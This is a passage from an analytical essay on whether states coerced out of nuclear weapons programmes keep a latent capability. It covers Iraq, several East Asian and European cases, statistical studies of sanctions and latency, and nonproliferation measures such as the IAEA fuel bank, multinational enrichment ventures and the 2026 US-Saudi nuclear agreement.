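The evidence that Saddam wanted to rebuild is much more indirect. *Regime Strategic Intent*, the Duelfer Report's section on his aims, acknowledges that Iraq had no written plan for reviving its forbidden weapons and no group of planners. Saddam's lieutenants inferred the goal from their long association with him and his "infrequent, but firm" remarks. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, said that Saddam was fully committed to acquiring a nuclear weapon. Huwaysh suspected that Saddam had lost patience by 2000, but had no concrete evidence. He also quoted Saddam as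 saying that Iraq did not intend to return to its old weapons programmes if the Security Council met its obligations.

*The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein* (emptywheel, 2009) argues that because Duelfer had found no written plan, he badly needed Saddam to admit the intention himself. This is a fair criticism. Duelfer wrote that Saddam's guidance was often implicit, so the lack of documents was not evidence either way. That may be true of a dictatorship, but it makes the claim about Saddam's intentions very hard to disprove.

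In a captured recording of an undated conversation with Aziz and others, Saddam said that if South Korea or Japan decided to make nuclear weapons, they would not need long to do it. He evidently understood the value of latency, though he was talking about other countries.

Saddam probably did want a nuclear weapon eventually. He had spent heavily on one before 1991, he feared Iran, and several close colleagues believed he still wanted one. What he would have ordered after sanctions ended is less certain. The Duelfer Report concludes that he meant to concentrate on missiles and battlefield chemical weapons.

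### Whether coercion failed or worked

People have drawn opposite lessons from these findings. One is that coercion left Saddam's intentions intact, which is probably true. But this gives the residue claim little support, because he had wanted the bomb long before anyone coerced him, and Iran, his main reason for wanting it, remained. His intentions may also have been negotiable. Senior Iraqis told Duelfer during the 1990s that Iraq might give up its forbidden weapons in return for a security relationship with the United States. Washington never tested the offer, so we can't tell whether reassurance would have worked on Saddam as it seems to have worked on Park Chung-hee.

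The opposite lesson is that sustained coercion left Iraq unable to act on its intent. By 2003 the only working part of a nuclear weapons programme it still had was its people, and their skills were fading. If hedging is latency with intent, Iraq had the intent but very little latency. As in Taiwan after 1988, the remaining experts achieved little once the facilities were gone.

Iraq's missile programme shows what could happen under a looser ban. The UN let Iraq keep missiles with a range of up to 150 km, so its missile engineers stayed in practice. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the engineers developed the Al Samud II after the inspectors left in 1998, the UN judged it to be forbidden, and inspectors supervised the destruction of 72 of the missiles in 2003. The engineers also drew up plans for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km. The comparison is imperfect, because missiles are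 easier to build than nuclear weapons and Saddam gave them more attention. But it suggests that permitted work similar to the forbidden work preserves a capability much better than moving specialists to unrelated jobs.

The pressure on Iraq might not have lasted much longer. In 1996 the UN began letting Iraq sell oil to buy food and other essentials, and Saddam's officials exploited the scheme. Iraq's illicit revenue grew from about $250 million that year to $2.76 billion in 2001. Russia, France and Syria argued for relaxing sanctions, and the Duelfer Report concludes that by late 1999 Iraq was close to ending them in practice. Yet Saddam did not restart the nuclear programme even while the inspectors were away, apparently because discovery would have ruined his chance of getting sanctions lifted completely. If sanctions had ended, he would have lost that reason for restraint. The invasion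 came before they did, so Iraq shows that coercion can suppress a nuclear programme while the coercion lasts, but not what happens after it stops.

The sanctions also helped ruin the economy and impoverish the middle class. Even if they worked, few governments would want to repeat them against a programme that had already lost its plants.

### How a real residue became an imaginary programme

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and could build a bomb by the end of the decade. They were wrong on both points. Iraq had hidden a huge programme before 1991 and lied about parts of it until 1995, so the analysts had good reason to be suspicious. They also had few sources inside the country and lacked what Duelfer called "ground truth" (PBS, 2004).

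The agencies were right that something had survived. Albright wrote that same month, in the revised edition of *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997), that Iraq still had formidable know-how and perhaps small quantities of equipment. Obeidi's barrel later proved him right. But the agencies wrongly inferred an active programme from what remained. Analysts who expected a revival took a shipment of aluminium tubes, probably meant for artillery rockets, to be material for centrifuges.

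The residue was poor evidence of a secret bomb programme, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government that is secretly building a bomb keeps its nuclear scientists together nine times out of ten, and a government that has stopped does so eight times out of ten because it needs engineers. An analyst who starts with a 25 per cent suspicion and learns that the scientists are still together should raise it only to about 27 per cent. Pay rises and new machine tools are similarly weak clues, and even a long list of such clues proves little if each has an ordinary explanation.

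Iraq could not easily have proved its innocence. In 1991 it had secretly destroyed some of its equipment and lost track of more, so inspectors could not account for everything on the old lists. Saddam also wanted Iran to think he might still have forbidden weapons, and worried that inspections would expose Iraq's weakness. Many of his senior officials did not know whether Iraq had such weapons. Even after the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group could not rule out that someone had moved weapons to Syria, although no prisoner supported the idea.

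A failed search is stronger evidence of absence when the thing sought is large. An enrichment industry needs buildings, thousands of machines and a supply of uranium gas, so the IAEA's 40 or more inspections that found none were good evidence that Iraq had no such industry in 1997. They were almost no evidence against something as small as a barrel hidden in a garden, and they could not rule out anything Iraq might have built after the inspectors left in 1998.

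## Whether coerced states hedged more than states that chose restraint

The states that outsiders pressed hardest are generally the furthest from a bomb today, which is the opposite of what we would expect if coercion led to hedging. Japan and Brazil can make bomb material, while South Korea, Taiwan and Iraq, which faced more serious threats, have no plant that could make it in quantity.

| State | Pressure to stop | Plants and material kept | Secret work afterwards | Later political debate | Latency today |
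|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Strong: threats to loans, reactor supplies and the alliance | No reprocessing plant; kept its power reactors and staff | Small undeclared experiments, 1979–2000 | Open, with wide support for a bomb in polls | Large nuclear industry, no enrichment or reprocessing plant |
| Taiwan | Strong: threats to nuclear supplies from its only protector | Research reactor and its used fuel, until 1988 | Bomb design and an unfinished separation plant in the 1980s | Little; the defence ministry rejects a bomb | Probably several years from a weapon |
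| Japan | Weak: the main dispute ended with Washington giving way | Everything | None known | Recurrent, mostly about hosting American weapons | Enrichment plant and tonnes of separated plutonium |
| Brazil | Moderate: suppliers refused fuel and technology | Navy centrifuges | None known since 1990 | Occasional remarks by senior politicians | Working enrichment plants, no plutonium stock |
| Iraq | Extreme: war, sanctions and intrusive inspection | None | Hidden drawings and parts, but no revived programme | None in public under Saddam Hussein | Very little |

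One column favours the residue claim, because only the states that stopped under threat are known to have done secret or undeclared nuclear work afterwards. But this partly reflects what each country could do openly. A Japanese chemist could learn to separate plutonium at Tokai in front of inspectors, while a South Korean chemist had good reason to hide the same work from Washington. Secret work also depends on how much a country's protector forbids, so it is a poor measure of how much the country wants to hedge.

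### Sweden, Switzerland, South Africa and Libya

Five states are too few to show whether coerced states hedged more, and none of them gave up the bomb entirely on its own initiative. Sweden and Switzerland came closer to doing so. Both were rich, neutral countries that feared a Soviet attack and had no ally promising them nuclear protection.

Sweden's military wanted a bomb in the 1950s. The government put off the decision for about a decade while scientists studied plutonium and reactors, and then signed the NPT in 1968. Washington opposed a Swedish bomb and sold Sweden cheap reactor fuel on condition that it was used only for peaceful purposes, but the decision was mainly Swedish. *Reactive Latency* (McKinney 2019), an undergraduate thesis that reprints Fuhrmann and Tkach's dates for each latent state, lists Sweden as having laboratory-scale capability from 1954 to 1972, so it kept some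 capability for four years after signing. It also kept just over 3 kg of separated plutonium, less than half a significant quantity, until 2012.

Switzerland took even longer. Its government declared in 1958 that the army should have nuclear weapons if it needed them, and voters twice refused to rule them out. Switzerland signed the NPT in 1969 and ratified it in 1977, but an official committee kept studying the weapons option until 1988. Switzerland does not appear in McKinney's table because it never had an enrichment or reprocessing plant of its own. If latency means owning such a plant, Switzerland had none, even while its government was keeping the weapons option under review.

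South Africa is the only country to have built a nuclear arsenal itself and then given it up. It made six uranium bombs, dismantled them around 1990, and joined the NPT in 1991. American sanctions from 1975 to 1982 had failed to stop the programme. The government gave up the bombs as the Cold War and the war in neighbouring Angola were ending and white minority rule was about to end. It melted down the weapons uranium but kept it, and later refused American requests to hand it over. Outside estimates put the stock at roughly 200 kg, or about seven significant quantities. Officially, the uranium is for making medical isotopes, and there is no good evidence that anyone kept it for a future bomb. But if South Africa had been coerced into disarming, it would almost certainly have had to give up the uranium, as Libya did.

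Libya had been under sanctions for years when it renounced its weapons programme in December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq and two months after Western governments intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. American aircraft soon carried away centrifuge equipment and bomb designs. In McKinney's table, Libya's latency ends in 2003 and never exceeds laboratory scale. Coercion left almost nothing of the programme, but the case is weak evidence about coercion in general, because Libya had bought most of the programme from abroad and had few engineers who could have rebuilt it.

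Political scientists count several of the states that chose restraint as hedgers. Vipin Narang divides hedgers into three types, according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*. Insurance hedgers, such as Japan and Germany, worry that the United States may abandon them. Hard hedgers, such as Sweden and Switzerland, have no close protector. Technical hedgers, such as Argentina and Brazil, have the technology but have not turned it into weapons. The Arms Control Association's review of Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb* describes the hard hedgers' position as "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never" and says they lack a domestic consensus for building the bomb.

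In this scheme, the type of hedging depends on a state's allies and domestic politics, not on whether anyone once forced it to stop. But the labels are debatable. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a study of Iran, lists the ability to produce weapons-grade material among Narang's criteria for hard hedging, and it is hard to see how Switzerland met that criterion.

### Whether coercion, danger or skill explains the hedging

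Coercion could lead a government to hedge by convincing it that its protector is unreliable or hostile. Taiwan fits this explanation well, since its most serious programme came after its promises to Washington. Iran, which is outside the five main cases, may fit it even better. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* says that Iran halted its dedicated weapons programme in 2003 because of international pressure and the risk of attack, and then turned to hedging. By October 2023, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks.

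All these states were interested in the bomb before anyone pressured them. Taiwan was already hedging by 1972. Iran had been secretly building its enrichment plant at Natanz before 2003, and the pressure that ended its weapons work left its enrichment industry in place. Hedging that looks like a reaction to coercion may just be the part of an old programme that survived.

A second explanation is that danger and industrial skill cause both the latency and the pressure. A threatened country with good engineers builds nuclear plants, which then alarm Washington. There is good evidence for both steps. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) found that alliances, lasting rivalries and economic capacity drive states towards latency, while concern about energy generally does not. Of the 32 latent states it counted, ten acquired nuclear weapons and another seventeen had a weapons programme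 at some point, so only five had never sought the bomb. *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (Mehta and Whitlark, 2017) found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence".

So a simple correlation between pressure and latency would not show how pressure affects latency, because latency also affects pressure. But danger and skill alone cannot explain the table. South Korea and Taiwan face at least as much danger as Japan, while Brazil faces hardly any, and all three East Asian countries have excellent engineers. If danger and skill were the full explanation, South Korea and Taiwan would have enrichment or reprocessing plants and Brazil would not.

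That leaves the possibility that coercion removes plants but leaves people and motives in place. This fits South Korea after 1976, Taiwan after 1988 and Iraq after 1991 reasonably well. But voluntary renunciation also leaves people and motives in place. Sweden didn't dismiss its physicists when it signed the NPT, and the Swiss committee met for longer than South Korea's weapons project lasted. If the people remain either way, coercion differs only in removing the plants, which reduces latency.

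### Why Japan and Brazil have plants and South Korea and Taiwan do not

The contrast in plants is the clearest pattern in the five cases, so it is worth checking whether pressure really explains it.

Washington didn't choose its targets at random. It pressed South Korea and Taiwan because they had weapons programmes and tolerated Japan because it had none. *Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, 2022) found a similar pattern more widely. The United States made more cooperative overtures to countries that ran laboratory-scale plants openly and fewer to those that tried to keep theirs secret. This selection strengthens rather than weakens the case that pressure worked, because the states Washington singled out were those that most wanted the plants for weapons and would probably have built them without interference.

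Timing is a better objection, because Japan's Tokai plant was nearly finished before Washington tried to stop it. Sellers had also become more cautious after India's 1974 test. Had South Korea started ten years earlier, it might have had a plant before anyone objected. If so, the two countries' outcomes differed partly because Washington had to stop a purchase in South Korea but close a nearly finished plant in Japan.

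Brazil is also a doubtful example of light pressure. Foreign suppliers refused it fuel and technology for fifteen years, which was much harsher treatment than Japan received. But Brazil did not rely on American troops, and it could build centrifuges without American help. South Korea and Taiwan risked losing their protector as well as their reactor fuel. Japan depended on Washington just as much as they did, but Washington chose not to use most of its leverage. So pressure short of war seems to limit hedging only when a state depends on a protector that is willing to exploit the dependence. Iraq did not depend on a protector in this way, and it took a war to limit its program.

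South Korea is still under pressure. It has no enrichment plant in 2026 partly because it is still waiting for American consent, so its lack of plants is only partly a result of the pressure in 1976. If Washington consented and Seoul built a large plant within a few years, that would show that coercion had limited the capability without removing the desire for it.

Plants can also be a misleading measure of hedging. McKinney's table lists Taiwan as latent only in 1976 and 1977, and not in 1985, when General Hau ordered preparations for rapid bomb production. The most serious hedge in the five cases therefore does not appear in the data that most scholars use. By contrast, the table counts South Korea as latent at laboratory scale from 1990 until the data ends in 2012, although the known enrichment experiments were tiny and stopped in 2000.

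### What the statistical studies found

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the best-known statistical work on nuclear coercion, political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that sanctions rarely stop a programme that has already begun, but do deter other states from starting one. The paper combines an analysis of countries worldwide between 1950 and 2000 with a new list of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

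Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, found that sanctions ended only three of 22 programmes that were already under way. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) discuss why the rate is so low in *Roundtable XI-9*, a set of reviews of the book. Governments that rely on American trade, aid or troops expect to suffer from sanctions, so they tend not to start programmes. Those that start anyway have usually decided that they can withstand sanctions. Sanctions succeed mainly when governments did not expect them or expected lighter ones. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before American laws of the 1970s made the threat credible, and Iraq and (for a time) Iran faced heavier sanctions than they had expected.

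The reviewers were mostly persuaded, but Julia Macdonald pointed out that the main nuclear exporters began restricting sales in the same years, which makes the effect of American threats hard to isolate. Andrew Coe disputed Miller's view that rewards work less well than sanctions. Coe thought the rewards offered to France and Pakistan failed because both countries expected to receive them whatever they did.

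Miller's argument creates a problem for the residue claim. A government may want the bomb but never begin because it foresees American sanctions. With no public threat and no ultimatum in the archives, a historian will probably list it as a voluntary renouncer. If there are many such states, comparisons of coerced and voluntary restraint are comparing states that Washington threatened openly with a mixture of willing and intimidated ones. Any true difference between the groups would then look smaller than it is.

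It also makes South Korea and Taiwan unusual. They were dependent enough to give in to pressure, and they had started their programmes too early to know what penalties they would face. A government that starts a programme today knows the likely penalties and is therefore more likely to resist them, so these two cases may be a poor guide to what it would do.

Mehta and Whitlark compared records of enrichment and reprocessing plants with records of disputes, sanctions and aid. They found that states with nuclear latency were as likely as others, or more so, to be targets of deadly military disputes, and more likely to start them. America's latent allies tended to lose aid and face more sanctions, while latent states outside its alliances gained some economic resources. If this is right, a government that hedges after giving way to pressure is likely to bring on more pressure and gain little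 safety.

Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence Without Arms*, is more optimistic about the benefits of latency. He and his assistants identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. He then compared how pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations before and after one of them became latent, using other pairs as a baseline. If the latent state was not racing for a bomb, the rivals' positions moved 8 to 12 per cent closer over at least the next six years. If it was racing, they moved 10 to 32 per cent further apart. UN votes are a rather indirect measure of influence, but the finding may help explain why Mehta and Whitlark saw few benefits, since they averaged over all latent states, including those racing for a bomb. A coerced state is at a disadvantage because its past makes it harder to convince others that its plants are harmless.

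Other studies examine why states become latent. McKinney's thesis analysed 5,840 yearly observations of countries between 1945 and 2000. In one version of the analysis, states with a nuclear-armed neighbour had about 2.7 times the odds of reaching laboratory scale. The difference shrank and lost statistical significance when McKinney also accounted for neighbours with commercial-scale plants. NPT members' odds of reaching the next level, a pilot plant, were about one-twentieth those of other states. The treaty may not be the cause, since governments that want such plants have more reason to stay out of it. *Causes of Nuclear Latency*, a chapter of Fuhrmann's 2024 book, combines a similar statistical analysis with a study of motives in 22 cases.

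None of these studies directly tests the residue claim, which is about what remains after a halt. Miller's main outcome is whether a state starts a weapons programme, so a state that gives up its bomb project but keeps a centrifuge plant looks the same as one that keeps nothing. McKinney and Fuhrmann's chapter both examine how latency begins.

The nearest thing to a test is preliminary work that Whitlark and Mehta describe, done with Molly Berkemeier and Paige Price Cone, on whether sanctions, military force and diplomacy make states give up latency. They found no clear effects, which is mild evidence against the idea that coercion reliably removes plants. But a study of rollback can easily miss coercion's main achievement in East Asia, which was to stop states from finishing plants, as in South Korea, which never had a reprocessing plant to give up.

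Whitlark and Mehta also raise the possibility that Washington could let a state keep its latency in return for giving up weapons work. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did roughly this. When a coerced state keeps its centrifuges because the agreement allowed it to, its latency is part of what the stronger power conceded rather than a sign of defiance.

### Nine states in a two-by-two count

No direct test is available, but we can count the hedgers among the nine states discussed here. In the table below, we classify a state as a hedger if there is decent evidence that officials deliberately kept a weapons option after the halt or renunciation.

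| | Hedged afterwards | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped under threat | 2 (South Korea, Taiwan) | 2 (Iraq, Libya) |
| Mainly chose restraint | 2 (Japan, Switzerland) | 3 (Sweden, Brazil, South Africa) |

Half of the coerced states hedged, compared with 40 per cent of the states that chose restraint. This slightly favours the residue claim, but several of the classifications are debatable. Iraq kept its weapons scientists together, perhaps on purpose. If that counts as hedging, the coerced share rises to 75 per cent and the claim looks strong. Sweden kept its laboratory for four years after signing the NPT. If we count Sweden as hedging but not Iraq, the voluntary share rises to 60 per cent and the claim looks wrong.

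Brazil could also be reclassified. Fuhrmann quotes a secret 1978 paper from Brazil's National Security Council, which argued that latency would increase the country's bargaining power. The paper predates Brazil's renunciation by twelve years, so it proves nothing about later governments, but anyone who thinks the attitude outlasted military rule would count Brazil as a hedger. If both Sweden and Brazil count as hedgers, as Narang's labels would suggest, the share of hedgers among states that chose restraint rises to 80 per cent.

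The result depends just as much on which states count as coerced. Japan counts here as a state that chose restraint, but a historian who thought American opposition had decided the matter would move it to the coerced group. Three of the five coerced states would then be hedgers, compared with one of the four that chose restraint. Adding Iran as a coerced hedger would also support the claim that coerced states hedged more.

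In the count most favourable to Iraq's critics, three of the four coerced states hedged, as did two of the five others. Even this is weak evidence of a link between coercion and hedging. If we assigned five hedgers at random among the nine states, the coerced group would include at least three of them about 36 per cent of the time.

The two groups differ more when we count plants. At the end of McKinney's data in 2012, none of the four coerced states had enrichment or reprocessing at pilot scale or above, while three of the five voluntary states did: Japan, Brazil and South Africa. Chance alone would put all three in the voluntary group about 12 per cent of the time. Including South Africa is questionable, since it closed its main enrichment plants in the 1990s, and if it is counted as having no plant, the figure rises to 28 per cent. The documents are better evidence that coercion suppresses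 plants, because we can trace it happening in them, as when Seoul cancelled the French contract.

### What a better test would need

A larger sample would help, but only 33 countries have ever been latent. Suppose that 70 per cent of coerced states hedge and 50 per cent of states that chose restraint do. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 90 states in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference. A simple count can therefore reveal a very large effect of coercion, but to detect a moderate one, researchers would need more information from each country.

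Researchers could start by measuring how much a state's capabilities changed between the year before the pressure began and five, ten and twenty years after the state gave way, with separate entries for plants, bomb material, trained staff and work on the weapon itself. Taiwan would then count as a serious hedger in 1985, and Brazil's large programme before 1990 would not make its restraint look insincere. Fuhrmann's before-and-after comparison of rivals is a reasonable model.

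Researchers should code the pressure just as carefully, recording what the stronger state threatened to take away, how much the weaker state depended on it, and whether the threat continued after the halt. They should also look for governments that gave way before anyone threatened them. Cabinet papers that mention likely sanctions as a reason not to begin a program would reveal some of them.

Intent is the hardest part to code fairly, because a researcher who knows that a country was coerced will be tempted to read its nuclear research as a sign of resentment. One remedy is to remove every reference to foreign pressure from the internal documents, then have coders judge only whether officials wanted to keep a weapons option. Even specialists disagree without such a safeguard. Whitlark and Mehta list Spain among the five latent states that never had a weapons programme, whereas Fuhrmann cites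 a 1987 report in the newspaper *El País* that Spanish officials saw their nuclear capability as a powerful deterrent against countries in North Africa.

Finally, researchers need cases in which outside pressure varied for reasons unrelated to the state under study. India's nuclear test in 1974 is promising because it made Canada and the United States stricter with many nuclear customers at once. Some of those customers already had their plants and others were still negotiating, often because of timing that had little to do with how badly they wanted a bomb. Comparing the two groups over the next twenty years would come closer to a fair experiment than comparing South Korea with Japan. The comparison would still require archives that Taiwan and South Korea have not fully opened.

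## Fuel banks, shared enrichment and promises not to enrich

Governments have tried three methods gentler than threats to stop enrichment plants from spreading. A fuel bank guarantees a country reactor fuel so that it doesn't need its own plant. Several countries can share ownership of one plant. A country can also make a binding promise not to build one. These methods can work well when a government wants fuel, but it is much harder to satisfy a government that wants a plant as insurance in case its protector leaves or its enemy builds a bomb.

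Iran is a useful test of these arrangements. Over fifty years, foreign governments have sold it reactor fuel and a stake in a French enrichment plant, and have pressed it to give up enriching at home. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The usual civilian argument for a national enrichment plant is that foreign suppliers might cut off fuel for political reasons, as Brazil's did in the 1970s. To answer that argument, the IAEA keeps a fuel bank of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, which it says is enough to power a large city for three years, at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, eastern Kazakhstan. Donors gave $150 million to set up the bank and run it for at least a decade, according to The Astana Times. They included the United States, the European Union, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the Nuclear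 Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

A country can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot get the fuel elsewhere. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force and be complying with it. It pays for restocking, may use the uranium only for reactor fuel, and needs the IAEA's permission to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on. The IAEA Bulletin makes clear that the country does not have to give up the right to build its own plant. Many developing countries had feared fuel banks were a scheme to take that right away.

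The bank opened in December 2019. No country had asked for any of its uranium when The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reported on it. The bank may still be useful, since it is meant for emergencies, but it is small. Assuming a large city needs about one large reactor, South Korea's 26 reactors would use up the stock in about six weeks.

South Korea has reason to worry about its supply of nuclear fuel. Kim (2026), in *South Korea Has Outgrown Washington's Nuclear Rules*, reports that its nuclear power company bought 32 per cent of its imported enriched uranium from Russia between 2020 and 2024. The rest came from France, Britain and China. The American government had praised this spread of suppliers as a model in 2015, but it is now spending billions of dollars to expand enrichment at home, partly to depend less on Russia. Kim argues that Washington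 can therefore no longer tell Seoul so confidently that foreign supply is enough. This is a fair point, but South Korea could also reduce its dependence on Russia by buying more from France or the United States, which would probably cost less than building its own enrichment industry.

Even a much larger fuel bank would not help a government that wants enrichment as insurance against military threats, because low-enriched uranium stored in Kazakhstan cannot replace the protection of American troops. At best, assured fuel makes it harder for a hedging state to claim that it enriches for civilian reasons, as Russian fuel for the Bushehr reactor did for Iran. The bank also excludes countries that break their safeguards agreements, and those are often the ones whose plants cause the most alarm.

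### Plants with several owners

Shared ownership of an enrichment plant can make a bomb programme harder to hide. Foreign staff would probably notice if the host country started making bomb material, and a host that seized the plant would offend several governments. Three ventures have divided up the technology in different ways.

| Venture | Owners | Plants | Who holds the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
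| Urenco, from 1971 | Britain, the Netherlands and German power companies | One in each founding country, later also the United States | The founding partners, later through a company they share with the French nuclear industry |
| Eurodif, from 1973 | France, with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran as minority partners | France | France |
| Angarsk, from 2007 | Russia, with small shares for Kazakhstan, Armenia and Ukraine | Russia | Russia |

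Urenco has been a commercial success, but it is a poor model for limiting latency because it gave centrifuge technology to two countries without nuclear weapons. Its centrifuge designs also leaked. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor, copied them and took them to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for bombs. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya.

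The minority partners in Eurodif and Angarsk are entitled to fuel but never learn how to make it. This is much safer, but it leaves them dependent on the host country. In the 1970s the shah of Iran lent $1 billion towards Eurodif's plant and acquired an indirect 10 per cent share, which entitled Iran to 10 per cent of the output. After the 1979 revolution the new government cancelled its contract and stopped paying. It later asked for enriched uranium, and France refused. The two countries settled their financial dispute in 1991, but Iran never received any uranium from the plant.

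Iranian officials have long cited Eurodif as proof that Iran needs its own enrichment, though they tend to leave out that Iran withdrew from the contract first. But they are right that owning part of a foreign plant doesn't guarantee fuel from it. Ukraine could make the same point, since it bought a share in the Angarsk centre a few years before Russia first invaded.

South Korea has also tried shared enrichment. Its nuclear power company has a 2.5 per cent interest linked to France's current enrichment plant, according to Kim, but the South Korean government still wants to enrich uranium at home.

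The idea of shared enrichment returned in the spring of 2025, when American and Iranian negotiators discussed a consortium of Iran and its Arab neighbours. The Americans wanted it to replace enrichment in Iran. Iran would accept foreign partners but insisted on continuing to enrich on its own soil. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks. Diplomats discussed versions of the proposal again before the war of 2026 but reached no agreement.

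The plant's location mattered so much because it determined whether Iran would keep its nuclear latency. Iran could expel foreign partners from a plant at home and run it with its own engineers, but it could not do that with a plant in Oman. A consortium on Iranian soil would therefore have left most of Iran's latency in place, though foreign staff would have given its neighbours more warning. A consortium elsewhere would have taken the plant out of Iran's control, so a hedging government would refuse it. A hedging state might accept shared ownership, but probably only if it could keep some latency.

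### The gold standard

A binding renunciation goes further, because the partner gives up any enrichment plant on its territory, whoever owns it. The UAE renounced both enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, and people in Washington began calling these terms the gold standard. Many members of Congress also count the Additional Protocol as part of that standard. The UAE then built the Barakah nuclear power plant with South Korean help, as PBS notes, and buys its fuel abroad.

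The UAE did not want to be the only country to accept such terms, so its agreement lets it seek a revision if the United States gives another Middle Eastern state a better deal. This clause made the promise easier to sign, but a US concession to another state in the region could now undo it.

Few governments have followed the UAE in promising not to enrich. Of the 26 US nuclear cooperation agreements in force, only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet the gold standard, according to *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026). Jordan refused to renounce enrichment and never concluded an agreement with the United States. Vietnam would give only a non-binding statement that it intended to rely on the international market for fuel. South Korea rejected a permanent ban in the negotiations that ended in 2015, and Saudi Arabia held out for more than a decade.

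The UAE had no enrichment plant to give up, and it wanted to show that its programme was harmless. When such a country promises not to enrich, it gives up little latency at first. The promise may matter more later, if the country's leaders change their minds but would lose their American nuclear supplies by building a plant.

Taiwan is a better test because it had worked secretly on a bomb and still had good reason to want a hedge. But the United States had pressed it into closing its reactor and separation plant about 25 years before it signed its current agreement, and it still depended on Washington for protection. A partner with enough leverage can therefore get a promise not to enrich from a state that wants a hedge, though getting it that way is not very different from coercion.

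Washington still has some control over partners that have made no such renunciation. South Korea, for example, needs its consent to enrich or reprocess material it has supplied. American law also lets Washington demand its material and equipment back if a partner uses them for a bomb. But a government that had decided to build a bomb would be unlikely to return them, and Davenport warns that this right would be hard to enforce and might come too late.

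### The agreement with Saudi Arabia

Saudi leaders have been unusually frank about wanting insurance against an Iranian bomb. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow "as soon as possible". Saudi Arabia has no power reactor, but it wants to make its own nuclear fuel and export it. A joint report by the IAEA and another international agency found that mining its known uranium deposits would be "severely uneconomic".

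In January 2026, four Democratic senators urged President Trump to insist on the gold standard with South Korea. In a letter published by Senator Edward Markey's office (2026), they warned that weaker terms "would make it harder to hold the line on Saudi Arabia". Trump had already promised to support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing.

Six months later the United States signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that does not require the kingdom to renounce either technology. The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, signed on 20 July and his Saudi counterpart on 22 July. The senators had correctly predicted the direction of American policy, but the pledge to South Korea was probably not the deciding factor. Saudi Arabia had refused the gold standard for years, and Menton notes that the Biden administration had also looked for ways around the problem. The Saudi agreement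 may now influence American policy towards South Korea, because Seoul can cite its terms, as can the UAE.

Under the agreement, the two governments will first carry out a two-year joint study, after which they may agree in writing to enrich uranium in Saudi Arabia. A plant using American technology could enrich uranium to 5 per cent or, after a second study, to 20 per cent. Reaching 20 per cent takes most of the work needed to produce bomb material. The Arms Control Association (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the deal, adds that the United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

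The administration has sent mixed signals about Saudi enrichment. Trump posted that there would be "no enrichment of material", and Wright said there was no near-term reason for it in a country without a reactor. According to press reports, one option is a "black box" plant, which Americans would build and operate without letting Saudi staff near the centrifuges. This resembles Eurodif, except that the plant would be in the country that lacks the technology. Saudi Arabia could seize it if relations collapsed, although it would have difficulty operating and repairing unfamiliar centrifuges.

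*Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) repeats a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia will be allowed to pursue it after ten years, alone or with another foreign partner. This term is not in the public text, but it could be in one of the two side letters that remain secret. If the report is right, Washington has accepted a delay instead of a permanent ban.

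Inspection is also weaker than usual. The United States has required new partners to accept the Additional Protocol since George W. Bush's presidency, with few exceptions, but Saudi Arabia will not have to. Instead, the IAEA will visit sites involved in cooperation with the United States, normally with 24 hours' warning. These visits should help inspectors detect misuse of those sites, but the arrangement apparently does not entitle them to visit undeclared sites elsewhere, where a government would be more likely to build a secret plant.

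Supporters of the deal argue that Saudi Arabia would otherwise turn to Russia or China, which would ask for fewer assurances. This is a serious argument about reactors, which both countries sell, but a weaker one about enrichment, because neither has shown much interest in giving customers that technology. Russia prefers to sell fuel for the whole life of a reactor, and a customer with its own enrichment plant would need less Russian fuel.

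Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August, which began a review lasting 90 days of continuous session. The agreement then takes effect unless both houses pass a resolution against it and can override a veto. Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced such a resolution on 15 October. On 1 December they expected a vote within days, but the resolution was unlikely to pass both houses, according to *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (Zengerle, 2026). AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicts that the agreement will come into force later in December.

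The new Democratic Congress could still obstruct the deal. Trump has also said the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, though the deal itself contains no such condition.

Neither government has dealt with the crown prince's stated reason for wanting a bomb, which is Iran. The agreement may keep Saudi Arabia from building a plant for some years, and American staff could make a later plant harder to misuse. But if Iran built a bomb, he would have as much reason to want one as he did before the agreement.

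### What the bombing of Iran removed

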